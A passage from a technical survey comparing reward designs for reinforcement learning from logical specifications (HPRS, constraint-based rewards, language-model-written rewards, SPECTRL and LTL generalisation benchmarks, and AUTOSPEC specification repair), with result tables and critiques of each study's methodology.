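Berducci and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2025, with eight simulated tasks instead of the five in their preprint. Four are variations on standard control problems: a cart-pole that has to duck under an obstacle, a lunar lander, and a two-legged walker on flat and on rough ground. In two others, a race car drives alone or follows another car. In the last two, a four-legged robot and a humanoid robot walk to a target.

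They compared HPRS with the following rewards:

- **Expert:** the original reward that came with each environment.
- **Weighted sum:** one term per requirement, with either equal weights or weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.
- **TLTL:** the robustness of all the requirements joined by "and".
- **BHNR:** a related reward that calculates robustness over a sliding window, so that the agent gets feedback more often.

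Berducci and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm's settings on the expert reward for some tasks, and for the others they used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for those tasks. If anything, this favours the expert rewards. They trained ten policies per reward and ran each for 50 test episodes.

Their evaluation score is separate from all the rewards. An episode scores 1 if it meets every safety requirement, plus ½ if it reaches the target, plus ¼ times the average share of the episode in which the comfort requirements hold. A car that completes a lap without touching a wall, and is comfortable half the time, scores 1.625. A car that hits a wall can score at most 0.75. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that were safe and reached the target. In the last two columns, Berducci and colleagues also weight that percentage by comfort.

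| Task | Expert | Better weighted sum | TLTL | HPRS | Expert, with comfort | HPRS, with comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 78 | 90 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 84 |
| Lunar lander | 72 | 91 | 0 | 91 | 72 | 89 |
| Walker, flat | 99 | 43 | 45 | 96 | 51 | 48 |
| Walker, rough | 29 | 3 | 0 | 85 | 17 | 44 |
| Car alone | 74 | 75 | 32 | 73 | 20 | 33 |
| Car following | 97 | 81 | 12 | 99 | 34 | 46 |
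| Four-legged robot | 96 | 73 | 0 | 90 | 23 | 44 |
| Humanoid | 99 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 23 | 28 |

When only safety and target count, HPRS did better than the expert reward on four tasks and worse on four. Its largest advantage was on rough ground (85% against 29%) and its largest deficit was on the humanoid (74% against 99%). Berducci and colleagues say that HPRS is within 5% of the best reward on every task, but this is true only when comfort also counts. The expert rewards presumably predate this list of comfort requirements, so the last two columns partly measure how well those rewards happen to match it.

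The weighted sums' results depended heavily on the weights. On the four-legged robot, the sum with equal weights reached the target safely in 73% of episodes, and the sum with decreasing weights did so in 7%. Both sums did well on cart-pole and the lunar lander and failed on the rough ground. HPRS, which has no weights to choose, never fell below 73%.

TLTL did much worse than in 2016, perhaps partly because of how Berducci and colleagues used it. If the joined formula requires comfort at every step, the cart-pole task is impossible, because the pole has to tilt to get under the obstacle. BHNR scored 0 on every task except the lunar lander, where it reached 49%.

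Adding comfort requirements usually changed the behaviour. When Berducci and colleagues trained the lone car with these requirements, it stayed below its maximum speed 99% of the time, compared with 36% without them, and its controls were smooth 70% of the time instead of 32%. But it spent less time above its minimum speed (48% instead of 89%). The four-legged robot almost never reached its minimum speed with or without the requirements.

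They also ran HPRS policies, trained in simulation with randomised sensor noise and motor response, on real one-tenth-scale F1TENTH cars. One car completed a lap of a 21-metre track and another followed a leading car. These runs show that the policies can work outside the simulator, but they include no comparison with a hand-designed reward.

### Constraints that set their own weights

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to let the learning algorithm set them. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged wheeled robot from Sony to stand up from random poses. They used only constraints, such as "the robot never falls" and "each joint ends within 0.001 of its target", with no reward. The algorithm maximises a weighted sum of the constraints, raising a constraint's weight while the robot violates it and lowering the weight once the robot meets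 it.

This is less expressive than SPECTRL. Each constraint applies either at one fixed time step or over the whole episode, so a user who wants q and then p must decide exactly when the robot should be at q. It addresses the same complaint about hand-designed rewards, and Ishihara and colleagues tested it against five of them. All five penalise falling and reward a pose close to upright. They differ in whether the pose reward comes at every step, only at the end, or for improvement from one step to the next.

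None of the policies trained on the five hand-designed rewards got the robot upright from the test poses, while the policy trained on constraints did. The best of the five rewards was the one for improvement, which resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. To make the comparison fair, Ishihara and colleagues trained their own policy with only the pose and falling constraints. They measured performance by 1/(pose error + 1) at the final step, which was also one of the five rewards, so the metric favoured that reward.

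The comparison is still uneven, because each hand-designed reward combines the errors of all the joints into one number, while the constraints treat the two joints of each leg separately, which gives the algorithm 12 weights to adjust. If one leg lags behind, only the weights for that leg need to rise. A designer could have split the reward in the same way, but would then have had to tune 12 weights by hand. Ishihara and colleagues say that a working reward may exist.

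The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Two existing algorithms for constrained or terminated episodes failed to learn the task from the same constraints, and a third was slower than the new algorithm. On the real robot, a policy trained with three further constraints stood up from all 19 tested poses.

### How people tune rewards in practice

The hand-designed rewards in these comparisons were written by people who wanted to publish a different method, so they might be worse than what a motivated engineer would produce. Among practitioners, 92% tune rewards by hand and 89% report that the result is suboptimal, according to figures that *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023). The subtitle of the 2023 paper names overfitting and invalid task specifications as the ways such rewards go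 wrong.

The figures suggest that five failed attempts, as in the stand-up task, are not unusual. Hand-designed rewards can still perform well in the end, since the flat-ground walker and the humanoid reached the target safely in 99% of episodes with the expert rewards. Ishihara and colleagues suspect that the published successes of legged robots took a lot of trial and error, which papers often leave out. If so, a comparison with a finished expert reward hides the main drawback of designing rewards by hand, which is the work it takes to find one that performs well.

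### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, language models have taken over much of this trial and error. In Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, a language model reads the environment's code and writes a reward function. The system trains a policy with that reward, gives the model the training statistics and prompts it for a better version. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka used GPT-4 and reached the level of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated environments, including one where a robot hand spins a pen. *CRAFT* (2025) reports that the search used 5 rounds of 16 candidate rewards, which requires 80 training runs.

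Eureka is still a common baseline, but recent reruns use newer models and sometimes a much smaller search, so they do not repeat the original experiment. *RDA* (2026) reruns it with GPT-5, and *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra with only two rounds of two candidates.

Reward code written by a language model has the same form as many hand-designed rewards. The prompt in *RDA*'s version of Eureka specifies a weighted sum of terms, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a large bonus for success. The language model chooses the weights, and a bad choice can still reward the agent more for cutting through an obstacle than for going around it. The advantage over hand design is that the system can try dozens of versions without taking up a person's time.

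The search also needs a score for picking the best candidate. The original Eureka used its benchmarks' existing fitness functions, and *CRAFT* uses the task's success rate, so somebody still has to define success precisely. For a task with stages and prohibitions, a SPECTRL formula could define success and check the result, while a language model writes the reward.

ROOT, from October 2026, is a more recent system of this kind. It stores every reward it tries in a tree, with the trained policy and the lessons from it, and can go back to an earlier branch when a change makes things worse. A second model is given videos of the policies and describes what is wrong with them. This catches failures that don't show up in the statistics, such as a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs.

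Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other systems that use language models, including Eureka, on seven simulated tasks in which robots had to run, trot, canter or crawl sideways. A panel of three vision-language models gave ROOT's behaviour an average score of 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best baseline. People who compared pairs of videos on three of the tasks preferred ROOT in 51–63% of cases, and the lower end of that range is barely above chance.

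The panel's scores are a weak measure of performance. For the trot, the panel gave one baseline 3.94 out of 5, although that baseline scored 0% on a metric that combines survival, speed, smoothness and the timing of the feet. On that metric, ROOT scored 86.8% and Eureka 79.6%. On the two crawling tasks, other systems scored higher than ROOT for coordination.

The one comparison with a hand-designed reward was on a real Unitree Go2 robot dog. Sadikoglu and colleagues ran ROOT's trotting policy, the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-engineered walking reward for 7 or 8 trials each. ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs, although the manufacturer's controller moved those legs closer to exactly in step. The hand-engineered reward was for general walking, so it may not have been designed to produce a perfect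 trot. ROOT's generated reward was also partly hand-designed, because the prompt for this task required five specific terms, including one for how long the feet stay in the air.

### Formulas against generated rewards

Nobody appears to have tested SPECTRL, DIRL or HPRS against reward code from a language model. The tasks in the two lines of work hardly overlap. None of ROOT's seven tasks has stages, and Sadikoglu and colleagues leave behaviours with several stages to future work. SPECTRL, in turn, can't express a trot, because the pattern repeats for as long as the robot moves, and it is hard to write a predicate for "like a crab".

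The closest test is in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026). They wrote formulas for six tasks with a small drone or a robot arm, using Signal Temporal Logic, the logic with time limits that Vasile and the other developers of TLTL had rejected. The tasks include hitting a ping-pong ball into a target, responding to a random cue, and performing steps in a strict order before a deadline. The competing policies trained on dense rewards produced with coding agents, in the manner of Eureka. The policies trained on formulas had the highest average success rate on five of the six tasks, and two of them also worked on real robots.

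The methods differed in their training algorithms as well as in the formula. The new method differentiates through the simulator to calculate how each action affects the robustness of the whole trajectory, and it trains a population of policies that share improvements but keep apart from each other. A reward designed by a coding agent might also have done better with these advantages. A cleaner test would train on the formula and on the generated reward with the same algorithm, give both policies the monitor's state to indicate which stage they are in, and count successes with a check that neither was trained on. The new method also needs a differentiable simulator, which SPECTRL and HPRS don't.

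A language model can also write the specification. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used one to translate one-sentence instructions, such as "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", into reward machines. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine behaved identically to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed, so a program could have caught them before training.

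They then trained policies on the expert-written reward machines, using a vision-language model to detect events from images. For comparison, they used the same model to judge progress or success on the whole task, and they also trained a policy to imitate the available data. Policies trained with the reward machines had the highest success rate on all 12 tasks. On the red, green and blue sequence they succeeded every time, while the best alternative succeeded 31% of the time. Their lowest success rate, 53%, was on a task where a robot closes and locks a drawer and a window. With perfect labels the same method reached 97%, so most of the failures on that task came from the vision model.

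Part of the gap comes from the need to remember which goals are complete. When the task was to reach a triangle and then a circle, the vision-language model's estimates of progress had a correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the images. Splitting the trajectory where the first goal was complete raised this to 0.99. A program could easily have tracked the first goal with a counter, but the comparison did not include reward code.

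General-purpose reward models are another alternative, because one model can judge many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such evaluators on videos of real robots. The best were good enough to rank complete runs. For step-by-step credit, though, the scores tracked how much of the run had elapsed more closely than whether the robot had done the task. These models are therefore a risky replacement for a compiled reward on tasks with stages, where a robot can look active while doing the steps in the wrong order.

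### The comparisons side by side

The studies describe tuning in terms of methods rather than hours of work, so the effort column is only a rough guide.

| Study | Task | Opponent | Tuning effort | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated arm, one goal | Weighted distances; fixed points | Opponent: grid search over weights. TLTL: no weights, but scales need matching | Average TLTL robustness | TLTL best, tuned distances close |
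| Li and colleagues | Simulated arm, three goals in order | Weighted distances; fixed points | As above | Average TLTL robustness | TLTL clearly best |
| Li and colleagues | Toast, real arm | Weighted distances and gripper error | Opponent: weights tuned by hand. TLTL: scales matched by hand | Success in 10 trials | TLTL 10 of 10, opponent failed |
| Berducci and colleagues | Eight simulated tasks | Expert rewards | Opponent: existing reward, with learner settings tuned for it or for the task. HPRS: limits for each predicate | Safe episodes that reach the target | HPRS higher on four, lower on four |
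| Ishihara and colleagues | Six-legged robot stands up | Five hand-designed rewards | Opponent: five designs. Constraints: tolerances, automatic weights | Final pose | Only the constraints worked |
| Eureka, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* reports it | 29 simulated environments | Expert rewards | Opponent: not comparable. Eureka: about 80 candidates per search | Each environment's fitness function | Expert level on 83% |
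| Sadikoglu and colleagues | Trot, real robot dog | Hand-engineered walking reward; manufacturer's controller | Opponents: existing controllers. ROOT: automated search, five required terms | Gait measurements, 7–8 trials | ROOT had the most regular rhythm |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six drone and arm tasks | Rewards from coding agents | Opponent: automated redesign. Formula: time limits and predicates | Success rate | Formula best on five of six, with a different learner |
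| Parac and colleagues | 12 tasks from images | Vision-language model judging the whole task; imitation | Opponent: the instruction only. Reward machine: written by an expert | Success rate | Reward machine best on all 12 |

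## Tests on specifications not seen in training

Most of the policies described so far were trained on one task each and had to be retrained for a new specification. Because specifications are built from a few reusable operators, an agent that has learned to visit q and then p, and to reach r while avoiding O, might be able to visit r and then p while avoiding O without more training. This is called zero-shot generalisation. DIRL's separate policies for the edges of an abstract graph don't provide it by themselves, because DIRL trains each policy only from the states where the previous one leaves the agent.

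A specification can be new because it combines familiar predicates in a new way, or because it uses new predicates in a familiar form. The experiments with SPECTRL have mostly tested new predicates, while SpecRLBench, which uses LTL, tests new combinations.

### Task families that follow a rule

In *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024) studied predicates that change by a fixed rule. An inductive task family consists of a base task, with a SPECTRL specification and a distribution of starting states, and two rules that produce each instance from the previous one. One rule changes the predicates, and the other changes the starting states.

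For example, the agent might start near (0, 0) and have to reach (0, 10). Each later instance shifts both points 0.5 units to the right, so instance 20 starts near (10, 0) and has its goal at (10, 10). In another family, a two-jointed arm moves a tower of blocks. In each successive instance, the arm takes a block from one place lower in the old tower and puts it one place higher on the new one.

All instances have the same abstract graph, but they need different policies because the regions at its nodes move. In the shifting family, an agent at (5, 5) should go up and to the left in instance 0, but up and to the right in instance 20. A network that receives only the position can't be right in both.

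### Predicting a network's weights

The 2024 algorithm, GenRL, learns a policy generator, a function that takes an instance's number and returns a policy for it. GenRL treats the weights of a policy network as a list of numbers and assumes that each weight w follows a simple rule from one instance to the next:

wᵢ₊₁ = κ₁ · wᵢ + κ₀.

GenRL computes the policy weights for each instance by repeatedly applying a rule to the weights for instance 0, with separate parameters κ₁ and κ₀ for each weight. For each edge of the abstract graph, it trains an ordinary policy on instance 0 and then adjusts the κs by random search. It computes the weights for all the training instances, runs those policies, and scores the κs by a smooth version of the lowest reward among them, so a low reward on one instance lowers the score. To get a policy for an unseen instance, GenRL applies the rule more times, with no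 further training.

Errors can build up with repeated applications of the rule. After i of them, the weight is κ₁ⁱw₀ + κ₀(1 + κ₁ + … + κ₁ⁱ⁻¹). If κ₁ is 1.1, the contribution of the original weight grows almost sevenfold by instance 20, and if κ₁ is 0.9, it shrinks to about an eighth. Fixing κ₁ at 1 would keep that contribution constant. But when Subramanian and colleagues tried this on a one-goal family, the average success rate on the training instances stayed around 20%, compared with close to 100% for the full rule.

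A smooth rule also can't make a policy switch abruptly. In the choice families, the agent must pass through g₁ or g₂ on its way to the goal, and the better option changes once the start has moved far enough. GenRL learns separate rules for the edges through g₁ and g₂, and a small decision tree, called a guard, picks between them. In the main results, the guard learned to pick g₁ up to instance 4 and g₂ after that. It can only learn a switch that happens among the training instances.

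### How far the predictions hold

Subramanian and colleagues trained GenRL on six instances and then tested it on unseen ones, raising the index until it failed five in a row. An instance counts as solved if at least 90% of 1,000 trajectories satisfy the specification. The table gives the number of unseen instances solved.

| Family | No obstacle | With obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, only the start moves | 116 | 59 |
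| One goal, only the goal moves | 21 | 15 |
| One goal, both move | 13 | 8 |
| Two goals in order, all move | 13 | 8 |
| Three goals | 9 | 6 |
| Four goals | 6 | 5 |
| Five goals | 5 | 5 |
| Choice, fixed goal | – | 7 |
| Choice, moving goal | – | 5 |
| Two choices in a row, moving goals | – | 5 |

The largest number comes from the family that needs the least adaptation. If the goal stays fixed, a policy that heads for it from anywhere would solve every instance. When everything moves and there are five goals, GenRL solves five more instances, a shift of 2.5 units at 0.5 units per instance.

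Longer sequences would lower the counts even if GenRL predicted every edge's policy equally well, because the success rates of the stages multiply. Subramanian and colleagues say the counts are lower with obstacles because the specification is harder, but they didn't test this explanation.

Each count also comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen by performance on the unseen instances. In the family where only the start changes, GenRL solved 116 instances after 200 rounds of training, then 99, 74, 15 and 109 at later checkpoints. A user who couldn't test on unseen instances might have chosen the checkpoint that solved only 15.

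One experiment does support predicting weights. On three one-goal families, a single policy that received the instance's number as an extra input solved at most one unseen instance, while GenRL solved between 4 and 10. Both used the same kind of random search. But in the family where start and goal move together, GenRL solved 4 unseen instances, while PSMP, a planning method that knows the environment's dynamics, solved 8.

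In 2025, Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues published a version under the same title with stronger baselines, including VariBAD, a meta-learning method that trains an agent to adapt to related tasks. VariBAD was competitive on tasks with one goal but got much worse as the number of goals rose. On the block tower, with four blocks for training and four for testing, it did about as well as GenRL but needed roughly ten times as many samples. None of the baselines generalised to the choice tasks.

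### Learning from one teacher per instance

GenRL's training becomes unstable as the number of training instances grows. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2026), Subramanian attributes this to a feedback loop in which early κs produce weak policies, whose rewards give little guidance for improving the κs. The rewards from different instances can also conflict.

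*Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* introduced DIBS, which breaks this loop by splitting training into two stages. It first trains a separate policy, or teacher, for each training instance, using any reinforcement learning algorithm. A penalty keeps each teacher's weights close to the previous teacher's. Without it, two teachers could solve neighbouring instances with unrelated weights, and no simple rule would connect them. When the penalty was removed in a family of drone tasks, the best run solved 3 unseen instances instead of 26.

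DIBS then collects states and records what the teacher would do in each. The states come from the teacher's successful runs, its earlier training and random starting points, because a generated policy may stray from the teacher's path. The teacher's actions may be poor in unfamiliar states, so a classifier filters out states that don't resemble those in successful runs. Finally, without using rewards, DIBS adjusts the κs by gradient descent to minimise the squared difference between the generated policies' actions and the teachers'.

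DIBS always trains on the first and last instances of a family, with others spaced between them, so every unseen instance lies between two training instances. GenRL's 2024 test instead went past the end of the training range. The DIBS experiments therefore don't show whether a robot could handle a taller tower than any it has practised on.

Across all benchmarks, DIBS solved 3.82 times as many training instances as GenRL and 6.19 times as many unseen ones. It solved 3.04 times as many unseen instances as VariBAD, which did slightly better than DIBS when there was only one goal. On the choice tasks, only GenRL and DIBS had any real success, and DIBS did better.

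Part of DIBS's advantage may come from better teachers, since GenRL depends on random search while DIBS trained its teachers with PPO for the arm and the drones. The comparison on the simulated car is fairer because DIBS used random search there too, and it still outperformed GenRL on tasks with several goals.

One baseline was a single network trained to copy all the teachers. It solved no unseen instances, but it received no information about which instance it was in. Giving it the instance's number would have made it a fairer test of whether the weight rule is necessary.

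Abrupt switches in the best route remain difficult. In one family of car tasks, the best route passes to the left of an obstacle for some starts and to the right for others, although the specification offers no choice. A single rule tended to send the car the same way every time. Fitting a separate rule to each of two groups of teacher trajectories fixed this. Subramanian suggests that such families may need a richer rule than a polynomial.

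Counting solved instances doesn't show where a failed policy went wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses demonstrations to train a network, called a certificate, that gives each state a number. The number should fall at every step towards the goal and be negative in unsafe states. The paper counts how often a new agent breaks these conditions on unseen instances, and agents with fewer violations also solved more instances. But the certificate is trained on only the first few instances, so a violation on a later one may come from an error in the certificate rather than in the agent.

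### SpecRLBench: new combinations of known predicates

The environments in *SpecRLBench* are of three basic kinds:

- **Letters:** a grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. The agent has 75 steps.
- **Zones:** a plane with regions in four colours. The robot is a point, a car or a four-legged "ant", and it senses the zones by laser or camera. It has 1,000 steps.
- **Arm:** a seven-jointed robot arm whose gripper must reach or avoid coloured regions. It doesn't have to grasp anything.

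The agents train on randomly sampled LTL formulas. Guo, Işık, Ahmad and Li, who built the benchmark, then test them on formulas from the same distribution and on five from outside it that are more complex. The predicates are the same in training and testing. The table lists success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs, first for formulas inside the training distribution and then for those outside it.

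| Method | What the policy receives | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Encoding of the rest of the formula | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals chosen by graph search | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | Pre-trained encoding of the automaton | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | Encoding of a sequence of subgoals | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
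| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal only | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

GenZ-LTL clearly performs best on the benchmark, but the benchmark's four developers also created this method. They trained every method for 15 million steps, using its official code and the same network sizes.

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to formulas with unfamiliar automata or longer sequences of subgoals. Length alone accounts for much of it. In the letter and zone environments, formulas inside the training distribution have two or three goals, 2.6 on average, and all those outside it have five. DeepLTL succeeds on 83% of the shorter letter formulas. If it stayed equally reliable per goal, it would succeed on about 0.83^(5/2.6) = 70% of the longer ones, which is its measured rate. The same calculation gives 72% for zones, against a measured 71%. These tests therefore give no sign that unfamiliar formulas lowered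 DeepLTL's success rate beyond the effect of length.

LTL2Action, by contrast, had a success rate of 1% on the longer letter formulas, where the calculation predicts 36%. RAD-embeddings had a success rate of 69% on the zones formulas, compared with a predicted 85%. Some of that shortfall may be due to the limit of 1,000 steps, because its successful runs on those formulas took 715 steps on average.

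### Which of these formulas SPECTRL can express

SPECTRL can express a plain sequence of goals directly, and alternatives within a stage become `achieve (a ∨ b)`. The benchmark's avoidance formulas need more care. An example is ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), which means "avoid a until b, then avoid c until d". The obvious translation is

`(achieve b ensuring avoid a); (achieve d ensuring avoid c)`

but this has the same loophole as the earlier example with the glass, so the agent may visit b, then c, then d. Adding a middle stage that consists only of states at b closes the loophole:

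`(achieve anything ensuring avoid a); (achieve b ensuring b); (achieve d ensuring avoid c)`

This matches the LTL formula if the regions don't overlap, the agent doesn't start at b and the task ends at d.

Two of the five in-distribution letter formulas and two of the five out-of-distribution ones join separate tasks with "and". One of these four formulas requires visiting four letters in sequence and another letter at any time. A SPECTRL user would have to list all five positions the extra letter could take in the sequence.

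SpecRLBench also includes formulas for endless behaviour, such as visiting blue and green again and again while never touching yellow. SPECTRL can't express any of these.

### What breaks first

Guo and colleagues varied one feature of the formulas at a time in the letter environment. In formulas without alternatives, the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as the number of goals rose from 2 to 10.

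Adding alternatives to each goal also lowered the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL. This is better evidence of confusion than the drop with length, because extra alternatives only make a task easier, since any trajectory that visits a also satisfies "a or b". The agent's ability to move around the grid hadn't changed, so the likely cause is the way these methods encode formulas. The calculation above showed no such problem for DeepLTL, but most of those formulas offer few alternatives.

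Every method did worse when tasks had more letters to avoid. Violations rose substantially for all except GenZ-LTL, which had the lowest violation rate but succeeded less often than before. On the endless tasks, GCRL-LTL broke a safety constraint in 18–56% of runs, DeepLTL in 3–37% and GenZ-LTL in 0–5%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that methods need to model safety constraints explicitly, as GenZ-LTL does. This is plausible, but GenZ-LTL also differs from the other methods in giving the policy only the current subgoal. Guo and colleagues didn't test GenZ-LTL without its safety component, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

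Harder environments lowered success even on familiar kinds of formula. The agents did worse with the ant than with the car, worse with a camera than with a laser, and worse when the zones moved. In a test with several agents, Guo and colleagues reused policies trained on single agents and added a central coordinator. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs when the agents had independent tasks and in 69% when they had to be in certain zones at the same time.

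New predicates are the biggest untested case. SpecRLBench leaves them to future work. *PlatoLTL* (January 2026) states that existing LTL-guided methods can't handle them, and proposes a method for generalising to new symbols as well as new formulas. GenRL and DIBS handle new predicates, but only ones that continue a known pattern. If the robot's next goal is in a different room instead of half a unit to the right, the weight rule has no pattern to extrapolate.

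*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) introduced StructLTL, which encodes each subgoal as a Boolean formula and outperformed earlier methods on unseen LTL instructions. Even when the predicates are known, StructLTL and those earlier methods rely on a function that gives the true value of every predicate in every state. A simulator can compute these values exactly, but a robot with a camera would have to estimate them.

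## Faults in the specification itself

An agent trained on a compiled reward learns the task the specification defines, even if the user meant a different one. The formula can be wrong, a predicate can mark the wrong states, or a correct specification can be too coarse to learn from.

### Wrong formulas, wrong predicates and coarse specifications

A formula is wrong if it is true of trajectories that the user would reject, or false of ones that the user would accept. The specification for the robot with the glass had the first of these faults, because it allowed the robot to drive fast until the step before it arrived.

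A predicate can hold in states where the user did not intend it to. Suppose q is a desk in an office, and a thin wall stands half a unit west of it. `reach q` holds whenever both of the robot's coordinates are within 1 unit of the desk's, so a robot in the corridor, 0.8 units west of the desk, satisfies `achieve reach q` without entering the office. If the corridor is quicker to reach than the office, the agent will stop there. Predicates can also be too strict. If the user draws the obstacle O so large that it covers the only doorway, no trajectory satisfies the specification, although the robot could do the task.

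A specification is coarse if its formula and predicates are correct but give the learner too little guidance. Suppose a robot must visit a hall and then a storeroom, and the hall has a sunken corner it can't climb out of. Every trajectory that visits the hall and then the storeroom does what the user wants. But a policy that only has to reach the hall may end in the corner, which counts as success, and the robot can then never reach the storeroom.

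A specification that is too coarse or too strict leads to a low success rate. If a formula or predicate is too lenient, the success rate can be close to 100% because the agent satisfies it without doing what the user intended. The user discovers this only by watching the robot.

### Four repairs for coarse specifications

The refinement software that Ambadkar and colleagues built, AUTOSPEC, is for coarse specifications. It works on the abstract graph, together with a learner such as DIRL. When an edge's policy succeeds less often than a threshold that the user chooses, AUTOSPEC samples runs of that policy and tries four repairs in order:

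1. It tightens the edge's regions. It cuts the target down to the part inside the convex hull of the target states that the runs reached, which is the smallest convex shape containing them. It also takes the last few states of each run that ended in a forbidden state, and adds their convex hull to the forbidden region.
2. It adds a waypoint. It takes the midpoint of every successful run, draws a region around these midpoints, and replaces the edge with two shorter ones that meet there.
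3. It splits the starting region. It fits a flat boundary between the starting states that led to success and those that led to failure, and starts the edge only from the good side.
4. It adds an alternative path. If another node already has an edge to the target, AUTOSPEC connects the starting node to that one, so the agent can take a detour.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested the repairs one at a time in a nine-room building, with DIRL as the learner.

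| Repair | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller target | A blocked room inside the target region | 15% | 85% |
| Larger forbidden region | A narrow, dangerous passage on the shortest route | 30% | 75% |
| Waypoint | A trip too long for one policy to learn | 20% | 90% |
| Split starting region | Starting states from which the goal is out of reach | 40% | 80% |

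In a fifth test, the direct path had a success rate of 0%, and the agent could satisfy the specification only after AUTOSPEC added a detour through another room.

The published algorithm keeps a repair only if it lifts the edge above the 99% threshold. No result in the table exceeds 99%, so the experiments presumably used a looser rule.

Some repairs also move the difficulty elsewhere. If AUTOSPEC splits a region in the middle of a task, the policy for the previous edge has to reach the good part. If it splits the region where the whole task begins, the robot can't choose to start in the good part. The refined specification then excludes runs that start outside it, so the higher success rate is measured over fewer runs.

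### Sound but not complete

The section on proofs relied on AUTOSPEC being sound, meaning that any trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Ambadkar and colleagues prove this separately for each repair. Tightening or splitting a region only rules out trajectories. A waypoint adds a requirement and leaves the safety constraint unchanged. When it adds a detour, AUTOSPEC applies the original edge's constraint to the whole detour, so a run that takes it also counts as a direct run along that edge.

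A complete method would also find a repair whenever one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no sound method can be complete, because even for the task "reach region G with probability at least p", no algorithm can decide in general whether a given policy succeeds. An environment with continuous states can encode a computer program so that the agent reaches G exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. This argument requires episodes of unlimited length. With a fixed horizon, a simulator can run the program until the episode ends, and the practical obstacle is a shortage of useful runs.

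AUTOSPEC needs successful runs to shrink a target, place a waypoint or split a starting region. The learner LSTS sometimes trains a random edge instead of the most promising one, and on a fixed map with 100 rooms it spread its training over all the edges. The last edges had no successful runs, so AUTOSPEC could not refine the specification. DIRL trained the edges in order of estimated difficulty, and with AUTOSPEC its success rate on the same task rose from almost 0 to about 60%.

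The earlier figures for the random 100-room maps, about 20% for DIRL alone and 60% with AUTOSPEC, come from the paper's main text. The appendix gives about 50% with AUTOSPEC instead of 60%. For the hardest edges, the main text reports an increase from below 20% to above 90% with AUTOSPEC, while the appendix gives 50–70% for the most common bottleneck.

These full-task figures are the products of the success rates of the four edges from start to goal. If three edges succeed 95% of the time and the bottleneck 60%, the whole task succeeds about 51% of the time. Four equally reliable edges would each need to succeed about 88% of the time for the whole task to reach 60%.

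The test covered only five maps. Each pair of neighbouring rooms had a door between them with probability one half, so some maps may have had no route to the goal. The extra training took little time, raising the total from 240 to about 390 seconds per map.

### Why refinement can't fix a lenient specification

If the original specification is too strict, a sound refinement can't restore the trajectories that the original wrongly excludes. If it is too lenient, refinement could remove the unwanted trajectories, but AUTOSPEC doesn't target them, because it evaluates a repair by how often the agent satisfies the written specification.

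AUTOSPEC's repair may even remove the wanted behaviours. Suppose most of the runs that satisfy `achieve reach q` stop in the corridor behind the office wall. If AUTOSPEC shrinks the target to the states these runs reached, the new target may lie entirely in the corridor, and a robot that goes to the desk would no longer satisfy the specification. In the example with the glass, the successful runs are the fast ones, so a waypoint at their midpoints would make fast driving easier to learn. The repair is sound in both cases, because the original specification allowed both behaviours.

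### How often people write the wrong formula

User studies of temporal logic give some idea of how common wrong formulas are. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied LTL over two years in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They started the project after two of them heard a roboticist give a short introduction to LTL containing an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Greenman and colleagues tested people's understanding of LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, and their answers showed which questions people got wrong. The researchers then put the best questions to 57 students who had had four lectures on LTL, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated English sentences into LTL, explained formulas in English, and judged whether a sequence of states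 satisfied a formula.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, is closer to SPECTRL because part of it tested participants on LTLf, which describes finite sequences. The participants were two classes of students on a course about LTLf, attendees of a research symposium on finite-sequence logics, and students on an embedded systems course who were new to temporal logic. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

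| Participants | Logic | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students after four lectures | LTL | 47 | 23 |
| 29 researchers | LTL | 28 | 15 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | LTL | 47 | 24 |
| 22 students, 2023 class | LTLf | 21 | 16 |
| 18 students, 2024 class | LTLf | 25 | 16 |
| 24 symposium attendees | LTLf | 34 | 20 |
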